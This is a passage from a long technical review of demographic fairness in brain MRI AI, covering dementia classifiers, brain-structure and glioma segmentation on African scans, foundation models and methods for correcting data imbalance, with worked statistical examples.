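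The difference between the highest and lowest AUC is a crude measure because it grows with the number of groups. If a model is equally accurate for everyone and each group's measured AUC has a standard error of 0.03, the average gap will be about 0.03 with two groups but 0.06 with four. Small groups have larger standard errors, which widen the gap further. This makes the small gaps in the study somewhat more reassuring, but a moderate gap between racial groups would be hard to interpret.

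The test set probably still included few Black patients with dementia. The NYU Langone evaluation data contained 2,193 T1 scans from people with a dementia label, and a fifth of the data was used for testing. If 9 per cent of the dementia scans in the test set came from Black patients, that would be about 40 scans, from even fewer people.

The labels came from diagnostic codes and prescriptions in medical records, within a three-month window centred on the scan date. Patients whose dementia had not been recorded were therefore labelled as not having it. If doctors miss dementia more often in one group, these labels will distort the model's measured accuracy in that group. Research cohorts in which everyone is examined avoid much of this problem.

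Huang and colleagues removed about 5 per cent of their hospital scans, partly because they differed too much from a standard template. They set the limits by inspecting the worst images, and aimed to exclude only those with severe damage or noise. But common templates fit some populations better than others, so researchers who use such a filter should check whether it removes more scans from some groups.

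### A system that uses more than scans

*AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose among specialised tools and combine their results into a diagnostic report. Some tools measure brain shrinkage on an MRI scan, and others process genetic data. The system also uses cognitive tests, daily functioning and laboratory results when they are available.

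Across 10,303 cases from six cohorts, AD-CARE correctly classified 84.9 per cent as normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Hou and colleagues compared its accuracy for Asian, Black and White people and for four age groups. They also gave the cases to ordinary language models without AD-CARE's specialised tools. On average, AD-CARE's results varied 21 to 68 per cent less between racial groups than those of the ordinary models, depending on the measure, and 28 to 51 per cent less between age groups.

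These are relative improvements, so the remaining gaps could still be large. If an ordinary language model's accuracy varied by 10 points between racial groups, a 21 per cent reduction would leave a gap of 7.9 points, and a 68 per cent reduction would leave 3.2. An ordinary language model is also a weak baseline for a diagnostic system, and a model trained specifically on brain scans would be more useful.

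The results also cannot show how fair the MRI component is. Cognitive tests and ratings of daily functioning help define the diagnosis, so they could make the system accurate for every group even if the scan analysis worked poorly for some. That may be good for patients, provided the tests are equally valid for everyone.

The racial comparison may partly reflect differences between hospitals. Two of the six cohorts came from hospitals in China, where 63 per cent of cases had Alzheimer's disease, compared with 20 per cent in ADNI. If many of the Asian participants came from these hospitals, they differed from the White participants in country, rate of Alzheimer's disease and clinical practice as well as race.

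A system could also use low education as a clue to Alzheimer's disease, because at one of the Chinese hospitals people with the disease averaged 11.2 years of schooling and cognitively normal people averaged 15.4. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine fairness by education, language or socioeconomic status.

### The checks side by side

The table lists the main comparisons. Where a study gives a numerical result only as an effect size, the table gives Cohen's f.

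| Study and model | Task | People | Measure | Gap | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, retrained network | Alzheimer's or normal | Women and men | AUC | f = 0.69 | p = 0.086 |
| Wang and colleagues, retrained network | Alzheimer's or normal | 70.6% European American, 8.8% African American, 1.5% Asian American | AUC | f = 0.06 | p = 0.976 |
| Wang and colleagues, retrained network | Autism or not | 87% male, 13% female | AUC | f = 0.37 | p = 0.321 |
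| Dsouza and colleagues, A4-MR | Alzheimer's or normal | 339 patients, 521 normal | AUC by sex | 2.2 points higher for men | Not significant; roughly ±5 points |
| Dsouza and colleagues, BrainIAC | MCI or normal | 871 with MCI, 521 normal | AUC by sex | 8.3 points higher for men | Significant |
| Dsouza and colleagues, MRI-CORE | Alzheimer's or normal | 339 patients, 521 normal | AUC by age | 10.5 points | Significant |
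| Huang and colleagues, Neuro-JEPA | Dementia and three other conditions | 19,325 T1 scans, 2,193 with dementia, before division into training and test sets | AUC by race, sex and age | Few large gaps | No significance test described |
| Hou and colleagues, AD-CARE | Normal, MCI or Alzheimer's | 10,303 cases; Asian, Black and White people | Spread of four accuracy measures | 21–68% smaller than in ordinary language models | No interval given for the reduction |

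Only one row in the table gives a p-value for race, and it comes from a study in which 1.5 per cent of the participants were Asian American. The sizes of the gaps by sex and age depend heavily on the model, even when the test data are the same. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model is fair just because a different model passed a check on ADNI.

### Software in clinical use

These studies tested research models, and none reports results by race for dementia imaging software that regulators have approved for clinical use. Neuro-JEPA's licence excludes clinical use. An approved product has its own training data, decision threshold and intended patients, so its accuracy in each group could be higher or lower than that of any model in the table.

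Memory clinics in the UK already analyse scans with methods developed from UK Biobank, where nearly all the participants with dementia are White. To find out whether such software misses more patients in one racial group than in another, a clinic would need to know the software's sensitivity and false alarm rate for each group at the threshold that doctors use. Several clinics would probably have to pool their results to have enough patients for this comparison.

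## Checks of segmentation models and of models used on African scans

Many diagnostic models rely on volumes from segmentation software, so a segmentation error can become a diagnostic error. Suppose a model treats a hippocampus smaller than 3,000 cubic millimetres as a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and the segmentation software is accurate for group A but underestimates volume by 10 per cent in group B. If a healthy person in group B has a hippocampus of 3,200 cubic millimetres, the software will record 2,880, and the model will treat this as a sign of disease. Training the model further would not reveal the cause, because the model does not receive the scan.

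Doctors use the outline of a brain tumour to decide how much tissue to remove and where to aim radiotherapy, and to judge whether the tumour is growing (Parida, Capellán-Martín and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Pre-trained Adult Glioma Segmentation Models Using only Post-processing Techniques*).

### The Dice score

Researchers usually compare a model's outline with one that an expert has drawn or corrected. The Dice score is twice the number of voxels that the two outlines share, divided by the sum of the two outlines' voxel counts. It is 0 if the outlines do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. If the expert marks 100 voxels as tumour, the model marks 80, and 72 voxels are in both outlines, the Dice score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80), or 0.80.

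The score does not show the direction of the error. A model that marked 125 voxels, 90 of them correctly, would also score 0.80, but it would make the tumour look too large instead of too small.

Dice scores also tend to be higher for large objects. A model that draws the edge 1 mm too far out on every side scores 0.86 on a spherical tumour 20 mm across and 0.93 on one 40 mm across. A group whose tumours are larger at diagnosis can therefore have better scores even if the model draws their edges no more accurately.

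Some competitions use a stricter, lesion-wise version of the score, which rates each tumour separately and gives a zero for any tumour the model misses or marks where there is none. If a patient had one tumour outlined at 0.90 and one false spot elsewhere, the model would score 0.45 for that patient, the average of 0.90 and zero.

### One brain structure in four groups

*Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues, 2025) tested how much segmentation depends on the race and sex of the people in the training set. It used HCP scans of healthy adults aged 22 to 35, on which a neuroanatomist had outlined the left and right nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain.

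The team compared three neural networks (nnU-Net, CoTr and UNesT) with ANTs, an older method that stretches hand-labelled scans, called atlases, to fit a new brain and combines their labels. They trained each network on one group at a time (Black women, Black men, White women or White men), with 30 to 33 people in each training set. ANTs used ten atlases from one group. The test set had 78 other people, 19 or 20 from each group.

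Matching the race of the training set to that of the person tested raised the Dice score by about 0.02 for ANTs and 0.01 for UNesT, but made no detectable difference for nnU-Net. CoTr improved slightly on the left side, but only when both race and sex matched. Matching sex alone had no significant effect on any method.

Among women, matching atlases to participants by race helped White participants but not Black ones, a difference not visible in these averages. On the right side, ANTs scored 0.82 for Black women whether the atlases came from Black women, White women or White men. For White women, it scored 0.80 or 0.81 with White atlases but only 0.74 or 0.75 with Black ones. One would not expect this pattern if a shortage of Black atlases were harming Black people.

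The atlases from Black people also led to underestimates of the structure's volume. With atlases from Black men, the average volume on the left was 28 per cent below the neuroanatomist's. Danaee and colleagues used only one set of ten atlases per group, so a few unusual brains or poor scans could explain part of this.

Balanced training produced mixed results. UNesT was most accurate overall when trained on 30 people from each group, and the gaps between groups were small. ANTs with ten atlases from each group still did worse for White women, whose average score on the right side was 0.74, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for the other groups. Danaee and colleagues conclude that balancing the atlases does not guarantee fairness. But the scores for White women had a standard deviation of 0.18, several times that of the other groups. If one of the 19 women's scans had failed completely and the rest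 had averaged 0.78, the average and standard deviation would both match those reported, so much of this gap may come from a single scan.

The effect on measured volumes is more worrying. In the neuroanatomist's outlines, average volume differed between the sexes and between Black and White participants. When the 16 trained models measured each side of the brain, the sex difference was significant in 28 of 32 comparisons, but the racial difference in only one. The racial difference disappeared even with nnU-Net, although matching did not affect its Dice score. A researcher who relied on these models would probably have concluded that volume did not differ between Black and White participants. Similar Dice scores across groups therefore do not show that a model measures volume correctly in every group.

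The analysis of volumes did not account for head size, income or education. The study also covers only one structure in healthy young adults, so it cannot show how well software measures the hippocampus in older patients. Danaee and colleagues cite a broader study by Ioannou and colleagues, which covered 78 structures and found racial gaps in some of them, generally larger than the gaps between the sexes. However, Ioannou and colleagues trained their model on outlines made by other software, which may have had its own biases.

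### Eighteen tumour models and 648 patients

Gliomas are the most common malignant brain tumours in adults. Since 2012, an annual competition called the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge has provided scans and expert outlines for training models. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 publicly available models, nearly all from this competition, on 648 glioma patients from two American datasets. Its main statistical analysis covered 569 of these patients, after excluding 72 whose reference outlines showed only swelling and seven with missing data.

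Differences between patients accounted for 31 to 72 per cent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the measure and the part of the tumour. Differences between models accounted for 4 to 22 per cent, so a tumour that was difficult for one model tended to be difficult for the others. The differences between patients include the shape of the tumour and the quality of the scan, so this does not mean that the models were biased against particular groups. The six recorded patient characteristics the team analysed explained only 2 to 28 per cent of the variation.

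Among those six, clinical features mattered most. Glioblastoma was the most common tumour type in these data. In other gliomas, Dice scores for the part of the tumour that brightens after an injection of contrast dye were about one standard deviation lower. Only 55 of the 576 patients left after the first exclusion had one of these other gliomas, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Ruffle and colleagues point out that the models were also trained mainly on glioblastomas. Patients with rarer tumours may therefore be under-represented, which a comparison by race or sex would not show.

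Scores were also lower for patients who had only a biopsy than for those whose surgeon removed all the visible tumour. The scans came before surgery, so the operation cannot have caused the difference. Ruffle and colleagues suggest that a tumour with blurred edges is hard for both software and surgeons to separate from healthy tissue.

The whole-tumour Dice score was 0.13 standard deviations higher for men than for women. The estimated probability of a true advantage for men was 97 per cent, just below the study's threshold of 97.5 per cent. Age had a weak and inconsistent effect.

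The six predictors were sex, age, dataset, tumour grade, extent of surgery and molecular diagnosis. Race was not included, so the study provides no evidence about whether these models are equally accurate for Black and White patients. Some of the patients may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores.

Manufacturers' documents are unlikely to fill this gap. Ruffle and colleagues cite an analysis of 691 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, 95.5 per cent of which had no demographic information about the patients used to evaluate them.

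### Tumour models on African scans

The standard BraTS data come mainly from well-equipped hospitals in high-income countries. In 2023 the organisers added BraTS-Africa, a collection of ordinary clinical scans from sub-Saharan Africa. Its coverage is narrower than its name suggests, since the 115 patients in the 2023 and 2024 competitions all came from seven imaging centres in Nigeria, according to *BraTS-Africa Advances Inclusive Medical AI* (DQBM, University of Zurich, 2026).

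In *Bridging the Gap*, Amod, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained on standard scans works on African ones. The table shows average lesion-wise Dice scores for the whole tumour, including the surrounding swelling, and for two smaller regions inside it. The enhancing region is the part that brightens with contrast dye. Its score in the last row is calculated from the reported average.

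| Training scans | Test scans | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing region | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 standard | 219 standard | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1,251 standard | 15 African | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 60 African | 15 African | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 1,251 standard, then 60 African | 15 African | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on standard scans scored 0.05 lower on the whole tumour in African patients but higher on the enhancing region, and its average score was the same in both populations. With only 15 African patients, the whole-tumour score has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

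Further training on 60 African scans raised the whole-tumour score from 0.75 to 0.91. This is stronger evidence of a mismatch, because it suggests that the original model had trouble with something specific to these scans. Amod and colleagues think the original model could not find the edge of the swelling in low-resolution images. The scores for the other two regions fell, partly because of one difficult patient.

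Training on standard scans still helped a model segment African scans. *Resource-Efficient Glioma Segmentation on Sub-Saharan MRI* (Sidume, Soula and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dice score of 0.62 for the swelling around the tumour when a network was trained only on African scans, and 0.85 when it was first trained on 1,251 standard scans. This suggests that much of what a model needs to learn about tumours is common to both sets of scans.

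Other results disagree about whether there is a loss, and how large it is:

- A review, *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, puts the fall in Dice scores on BraTS-Africa at 3 to 5 per cent for models trained mostly on North American and European data.
- Amod and colleagues cite a 2022 combination of models by Zeineldin and colleagues, which scored 0.97 for the whole tumour on a small African test set and 0.93 on standard scans. No African training scans were yet available in the competition.
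- Musah, Amoako-Atta and Otu (2025), in *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods*, found that mixing standard and African scans did not improve every tumour region compared with training on African scans alone.
- *Generative Style Transfer for MRI Image Segmentation* (2025) found no significant difference between models trained with and without African scans.

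The last result is only weak evidence that African scans are unnecessary. The Dice score of 0.93 comes from cross-validation, in which each part of the combined data is used in turn as the test set. If those data had the same mix as in the study by Amod and colleagues, fewer than one scan in 20 was African, so even a large error on them would barely change the average.

Models adapted to African scans can score very well on them. In the 2025 competition, Parida and colleagues' system scored 0.93 for whole tumour on hidden African test scans and 0.88 on the standard adult task. The standard task also included people who had already had treatment, and surgery changes the appearance of the brain, so the difference in scores does not show that the system works better for African patients.

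High averages can also hide a few serious failures. When Parida and colleagues removed small false spots and corrected mislabelled regions, Dice scores on an African set of 35 patients rose by no more than 0.001. Yet the system's competition score, which penalises very poor outlines heavily, improved by 14.9 per cent, while the standard score improved by only 0.9 per cent. They attribute the difference largely to poor image quality, which led the original model to mark healthy tissue as tumour.

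### Foundation models on African and non-African data

*Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compared four foundation models on two tasks. The first, distinguishing people with dementia from healthy people, used scans of 50 people from Nigeria and 97 from OASIS-4, an American clinical dataset. The second, on tumours, used 146 BraTS-Africa scans and 150 scans from the Netherlands, so that a difference in sample size could not explain a gap in performance between the two groups.

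The team randomly divided each dataset in half five times, using one half for training and the other for testing. BrainIAC and 3DINO are general models, to which they added a part trained for each task. MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2 are designed for segmentation and outlined the tumours without further training. The first row of the table shows results for ordinary networks with no pretraining. The last column shows results after the team added another 625 Dutch scans to the training set.

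| Model | Dementia AUC, Nigeria | Dementia AUC, US | Tumour Dice, Africa | Tumour Dice, Netherlands | Netherlands, 625 more training scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| BrainIAC | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3DINO | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MedSAM2 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 | – |
| Medical-SAM2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.70 | – |

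Scores were higher on the African data in four of the ten comparisons and lower in six. Mouheb and colleagues conclude that the foundation models have no inherent bias against African cohorts. The direction of the gaps is inconsistent, but in the four largest, of 0.07 to 0.13, scores were always higher on the American or Dutch data.

For two of the three models, the gain from the extra Dutch scans was larger than any of these gaps. The scans raised the Dice score by 0.20 for the network without pretraining and by 0.18 for BrainIAC, but by only 0.04 for 3DINO. This supports the view that small datasets hold back African results. But the team measured these gains only on other Dutch patients, so the experiment does not show how much the extra scans would help a model used in Nigeria, or whether 625 more African scans would help as much.

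For BrainIAC and 3DINO, the team trained the task-specific part separately on each dataset, so the African results come from models that had already learned from African scans. These results therefore don't show how well a finished Western model would work in Africa. An African hospital that bought a model trained only on American or Dutch patients could get worse results.

### Age as a shortcut in the Nigerian data

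The dementia result has a more serious problem. *A labeled Clinical-MRI dataset of Nigerian brains* (Wogu, Filima and colleagues, 2023) describes 32 people with dementia, with an average age of 65, and 36 healthy people, with an average age of 33. A model could do well on these data just by separating old brains from young ones.

The age gap is so large that a rule using age alone would have an AUC of about 0.95, if ages in each group follow a bell curve. Mouheb and colleagues used 50 people from a later release of this dataset, and their best model reached only 0.86. That model may have recognised some signs of dementia, but its score isn't evidence that it did. Mouheb and colleagues also warn that the models may have relied partly on age.

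A model could also use the imaging centre as a shortcut. All 36 healthy people came from one region of Nigeria, but 13 of the 32 people with dementia came from another. A model that gave scans from the second region the highest dementia scores and scored the rest at random would have an AUC of 0.70.

Even without these shortcuts, 50 people are too few for a precise comparison. BrainIAC's AUCs in Nigeria and the United States differ by 0.05, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. The dementia results are therefore compatible with a substantial disadvantage for Nigerian patients, no difference, or an advantage.

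### Tumour prompts from the correct answers

MedSAM2 had the best tumour score on African scans, 0.86, but it requires a prompt, in this case a box around the tumour on one slice of the scan. Mouheb and colleagues drew the box from the expert's outline. This gave the model the tumour's approximate location and size on that slice. In a clinic, somebody would have to find the tumour before using the model.

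MedSAM2 was also given prompts for the Dutch scans, so the prompts do not obviously favour either population, but they could hide a gap in accuracy between the two. If poor images make a model more likely to miss a tumour or to mark one in the wrong place, a box around the right area prevents many of those mistakes. Parida and colleagues had to correct areas wrongly marked as tumour in their outlines of African scans. BrainIAC and 3DINO did not receive prompts, so their scores are a better guide to how models perform without help.

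### Scanner, disease stage and population

None of the comparisons described here isolates the effect of being African. The Nigerian dementia scans were made on 0.3 and 1.5 tesla scanners, and Amod and colleagues describe late diagnosis of tumours and limited access to stronger scanners in sub-Saharan Africa. The tumour types also differ, since 51 of the 146 BraTS-Africa patients did not have a glioma, whereas the Dutch dataset is a glioma collection.

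These differences can cancel out. A blurred scan makes the edge of a tumour harder to find, which lowers the Dice score, but a late diagnosis often means a larger tumour, which raises it. A model could then have the same average score on African scans as on other scans, even if it would do worse on the African scans when comparing tumours of the same size.

Software may not be able to make up for a poor scan. *Training Beyond Convergence* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who used software to double the resolution of the images but did not get better outlines. They concluded that the scanner had never recorded the missing detail. If missing detail is the main cause of a gap in accuracy, adding more African scans of the same quality would help less than improving the scanners.

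To separate these causes, researchers could scan the same Nigerian patients on a local machine and a stronger one and compare the outlines. They could also lower the resolution of Dutch scans to match the African ones and see whether accuracy falls by a similar amount. Testing models on patients of African descent in American or European hospitals would reduce differences between scanners, but tumour datasets would have to record race or ancestry. BraTS-Africa lacks more basic details, including its patients' age and sex.

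## Correcting imbalance in data already collected

A research team with few scans from an under-represented group can change which scans the model learns from, how much each one counts, the images themselves, or how doctors turn the model's scores into decisions. Most of these corrections cost far less than scanning more people. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a heart MRI study, groups corrections by whether they are applied before, during or after training.

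A correction can shrink the performance gap between two groups without improving the model for either. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B. Raising group B's AUC to 0.88 leaves a gap of 0.02, but so does lowering group A's to 0.82, which is called levelling down. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) cites evidence that large networks usually become more equal by levelling down, and often get worse for both groups.

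One study compared ten corrections with ordinary training on ten medical imaging datasets, training more than 7,000 models. No correction did significantly better than ordinary training. Two of the datasets came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), but together they held only 660 scans, and for these the study examined age and sex, not race. How the study chose between versions of a model had more effect. Teams usually keep the version with the best overall result on a validation set, but keeping the version that does best for the worst-off group could help that group.

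### Balanced sampling and oversampling

In balanced sampling, a team keeps everyone in the smallest group and draws the same number of people at random from every other group. With 950 people from group A and 50 from group B, it trains on 50 of each and discards 900 scans. This makes sense only if predictions for group B depend much more on group B's scans than on group A's. In ABCD, balanced samples narrowed the gaps between Black and White children, though the largest gaps, in structural MRI, did not close.

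Du, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, tested balancing on a network that turns a shortened MRI scan into a full-quality image. With ordinary training on OASIS scans, the images were more accurate for women than men, and for younger than older adults. These gaps remained after the team balanced the training set by sex and age. When they also balanced each small batch of scans that the network processed, image quality fell slightly for men and in all three age groups. However, this was a mild test of balancing, because women made up only 62 per cent of the original dataset.

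Oversampling keeps every scan and repeats those from the smaller group. In the example above, each person in group B would appear 19 times, but the network would still be trained on only 50 different brains from that group and may memorise them. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, oversampled scarce groups in all their models. When men made up 10 per cent of the training data, a network that estimated people's age from UK Biobank scans was still wrong by an average of 3.9 years for men and 3.0 for women.

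### Reweighting

A team can get a similar effect by multiplying each person's loss by a weight. One common formula aims to break a link between group and diagnosis:

weight = (group's share of the data × diagnosis's share of the data) / share with both

Stanley and colleagues used this method on their simulated brains, in which the invented group's mark was more common among those with the disease.

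| | Disease, marked | Disease, unmarked | Healthy, marked | Healthy, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains | 700 | 300 | 301 | 701 |
| Weight | 0.71 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| Weighted number | 500 | 500 | 501 | 501 |

After weighting, the mark no longer helps predict the disease, so this method almost closed the gaps the mark had caused.

The formula does not correct for scarcity alone. If group B supplies 5 per cent of the scans and the disease is equally common in both groups, every weight equals 1. To correct for scarcity, the team has to weight each group by the inverse of its share. In the earlier example with two slopes, this helped group B but hurt group A. Large weights also magnify errors. If clinicians have misdiagnosed one of ten patients in group B, that mistake gets the same large weight as each of the nine correct diagnoses.

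### Survey weights

Survey weights correct for differences between the people who volunteer for a study and the population it is meant to represent. Researchers estimate each participant's chance of having joined, usually by comparing participants with a census, and weight the participant by the inverse of that chance. People in poor health were less than half as common in UK Biobank as among those eligible to join, so weighting on health alone would count each of them about 2.1 times. In practice, weights combine many characteristics, such as age, education and housing. The ABCD study provides weights that match its families to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

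Weighting assumes that volunteers resemble non-volunteers who share their recorded characteristics. The ABCD children who passed the strict motion cut-off show how this assumption can fail. A weight of 4.3 for each of the 410 Black children and 2.7 for each of the 2,266 White children would restore the racial mix of the whole cohort. But those 410 children kept still, and each would represent about three others, many of whom did not. If the relationship between brain and test scores is different in restless children, weighting would not reveal the difference. Weighting is also impossible for a group with no scans.

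Unequal weights also make a dataset behave like a smaller one. Suppose a training set contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the target population is evenly divided. Each person in group B then gets nine times the weight of each person in group A. The 100 people provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted people, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

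### Adapting a model with 10 to 100 Black children

Domain adaptation uses a little data from one population to adjust a model built on another. *Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction*, which eLife published in 2026 with its reviews, tests four versions of the method in ABCD. The researchers trained models on White children to predict a score that combined seven cognitive tests, using each of 80 MRI measures separately, such as cortical volume or brain activity during a memory task. They then added data from 10 to 100 Black children, in steps of ten, and measured the prediction errors for other Black children.

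The simplest option was to put the extra children into the training set and treat them like everyone else. The study compares this with four methods:

- Balanced weighting counts errors on the Black children much more heavily than errors on the White children.
- Two-stage TrAdaBoost retrains the model many times, each time reducing the weight of White children whose data conflict with the pattern among the Black children.
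- Feature augmentation trains a second model on the Black children, with the first model's prediction as an extra input.
- Linear interpolation trains one model on each group and blends their coefficients.

For balanced weighting, the researchers set the importance of the Black children to 0.8, so the model in effect minimises 0.2 times the average loss among White children plus 0.8 times the average loss among Black children. If a training set contained 2,000 White and 10 Black children, each Black child would count 800 times as much as each White child. By the formula for survey weights, those 2,010 children would give about as much statistical precision as 16 equally weighted children.

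Before adaptation, the models trained on White participants lost the most accuracy on Black children when they used structural or diffusion MRI, and the least when they used functional connectivity. Adaptation helped most where the loss had been largest. With structural MRI, it clearly reduced errors compared with simply adding the same children to the training data. With functional connectivity, it made almost no difference and occasionally increased errors.

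Balanced weighting did best, but by a small margin. Its advantage over simple inclusion, summed across sample sizes from 30 to 100 Black children, was 11.75, compared with 10.78 for TrAdaBoost, the weakest method. These totals correspond to average reductions in error of about 0.17 and 0.15 on a standardised scale. The more practical difference is that balanced weighting and TrAdaBoost also worked with only 10 Black children, while the other two methods were unstable below 30.

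### The reviewers' objections

The study's title and conclusions concern disparities between groups, but it reports the adapted models' errors only for Black children. One reviewer objects that better predictions for Black children do not show that the gap narrowed, and asks for the accuracy for White children after adaptation. That accuracy could well have fallen, since White children's errors carried only a fifth of the total weight in the training loss.

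The reviewers also consider simple inclusion a weak comparison, because ten children barely affect a model trained on a much larger group. One suggests a balanced sample with 90 to 150 Black children. Another proposes a model trained only on the same 10 to 100 Black children, and a model trained on all the children with a separate slope for each brain measure in each group. If either of these simple models did as well, there would be little reason to use domain adaptation.

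The most serious doubt is whether the adapted models learned anything new about brains or only corrected a constant error. Suppose a White-trained model underestimates three Black children's scores by 1, 5 and 9 points. Adding 5 points to every prediction changes the errors to 4, 0 and 4 points, and the average error falls from 5 points to 2.7, but the model still ranks the children in the same order. Ten children may be enough for a rough version of this recalibration. The study found a similar pattern of benefits with a second measure, the share of variation in scores that the model explains, but that measure also improves when a constant error disappears. Removing a constant error would not change the correlation between predicted and actual scores, so reporting that correlation would help to settle the question.

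The statistical tests also treat repeated random draws from the same children, and 80 overlapping MRI measures, as independent, so they overstate the certainty that balanced weighting is best. The strong correlation (0.79) between the initial gap and the benefit is partly automatic, because measures with larger gaps have more room to improve.

The gain for Black children in structural MRI is probably real. One reviewer estimates from the graphs that errors fell by 10 to 20 per cent for some structural measures with data from only ten Black children. Recalibration alone would be useful to a clinic that needed accurate scores, but a team can do it with a much simpler method.

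### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the model at each step to reduce the loss in the group where it is highest, instead of the average loss. It therefore assumes that this group's loss can be reduced.

In the example with two slopes, suppose that memory scores also vary more around the line in group B, which adds 0.3 to its squared error. Group B then has the higher error whichever slope the model uses, so worst-group training would adopt group B's slope of 0.5. This would add 0.25 to group A's error, four times as much as under equal weighting.

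Pombo and colleagues tested the method on networks that predicted sex from brain scans, with older people making up 0, 1, 10 or 25 per cent of the training set. It improved results for the worst-off group, but only marginally at 0 and 1 per cent. The method can learn from errors on a group only if the data include some of its members. In a second task, predicting whether a person had a large volume of white matter lesions, worst-group training did not help the scarcest group when that group made up 1 per cent of the data.

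### Removing signs of sex or race

Other corrections are meant to stop a model from detecting a person's group. In adversarial training, one part of the network turns the scan into features, a second part uses those features to predict the diagnosis, and a third uses them to predict the group. Training adjusts the features so that they are useful for predicting the diagnosis but not the group.

Correlation removal, a simpler method for lists of brain measurements, subtracts from each measurement the part that group membership predicts. This can create a bias where none existed. Suppose healthy people in groups A and B have hippocampi of the same size, and the disease shrinks the hippocampus by 600 cubic millimetres. If half of group A but only a quarter of group B is ill, group A's average will be 150 cubic millimetres smaller. Correlation removal deletes this difference, so a healthy person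 in group A will appear to have a larger hippocampus than a healthy person in group B.

Hiding the group works better when its signs lie far from those of the disease. In the simulated brains of Stanley and colleagues, hiding the group left large gaps when the group's mark was next to the diseased region. When the mark was on the other side of the brain, it cut the gap in sensitivity from 17 to 5 percentage points and the gap in false alarms from 12 to 4. Because the signs of sex and race in real scans are mainly anatomical, Avci and colleagues recommend identifying and controlling only the features that carry them.

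*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies, some of which edit the image to hide the patient's age or sex. The strategies did not differ significantly in how much AUC varied between groups. One of the editing methods had the lowest AUC for the worst-off group.

### Scanner harmonisation

If one hospital's scanner makes every hippocampus look slightly larger, a model may confuse the hospital with the state of its patients' brains. Harmonisation tries to remove such differences. ComBat, a widely used method, first estimates the value to expect for each person from characteristics such as age, sex and diagnosis. It then estimates how far each site's measurements are shifted and stretched:

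harmonised value = expected value + (measured value − expected value − site's shift) / site's stretch

Suppose ComBat predicts a hippocampal volume of 3,000 cubic millimetres, and the scanner adds 100 and multiplies differences from the predicted volume by 1.5. If the scanner records 3,250, ComBat subtracts the predicted 3,000 and the added 100, which leaves 150. It divides this by 1.5 and adds the result to 3,000, giving a harmonised volume of 3,100.

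The calculation depends on having comparable people at different sites. Suppose group A averages 3,400 cubic millimetres and group B 3,300 at one hospital, and they average 3,300 and 3,200 at another. The scanner evidently accounts for a difference of 100 and the group for another 100. But if the first hospital scans only group A and the second only group B, the averages are 3,400 and 3,200, and we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the scanner. Harmonising by hospital would then give both groups the same average and erase any real difference between them. The Nigerian dementia data have a similar problem. All the healthy people came from one region, so harmonising by region could remove signs of dementia.

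Ho and colleagues harmonised their measurements with a version of ComBat that allows for curved changes with age. They aligned healthy people's measurements across racial and ethnic groups and applied the same adjustments to the patients' measurements. The models still missed more Black and Hispanic patients than White patients, so average differences between healthy people in different groups are unlikely to be the main cause of those gaps.

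### Synthetic scans

A generative model can produce artificial scans to enlarge a small group. CounterSynth, developed by Pombo and colleagues, does this by smoothly deforming real scans. To make a woman's scan look like a man's, for example, one network generates a deformation, a second checks whether the result looks real, and a third checks whether it looks male. Because the method moves existing tissue instead of generating new tissue, it should preserve most signs of disease.

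The table shows the average error, in years, when networks estimated age from scans of UK Biobank participants.

| Men's share of real training scans | Men, real scans only | Men, synthetic scans added | Women, real scans only | Women, synthetic scans added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.14 | 3.89 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 10% | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.01 | 2.91 |
| 25% | 3.80 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.89 |

Here the scarce group benefited without any loss to the larger group. But the information about men came from the 15,000 other UK Biobank participants, roughly half of them men, on whose scans the team had trained CounterSynth. A team with no scans of a group would have to find some in another dataset to train such a generator, and the generator would then carry over that dataset's peculiarities.

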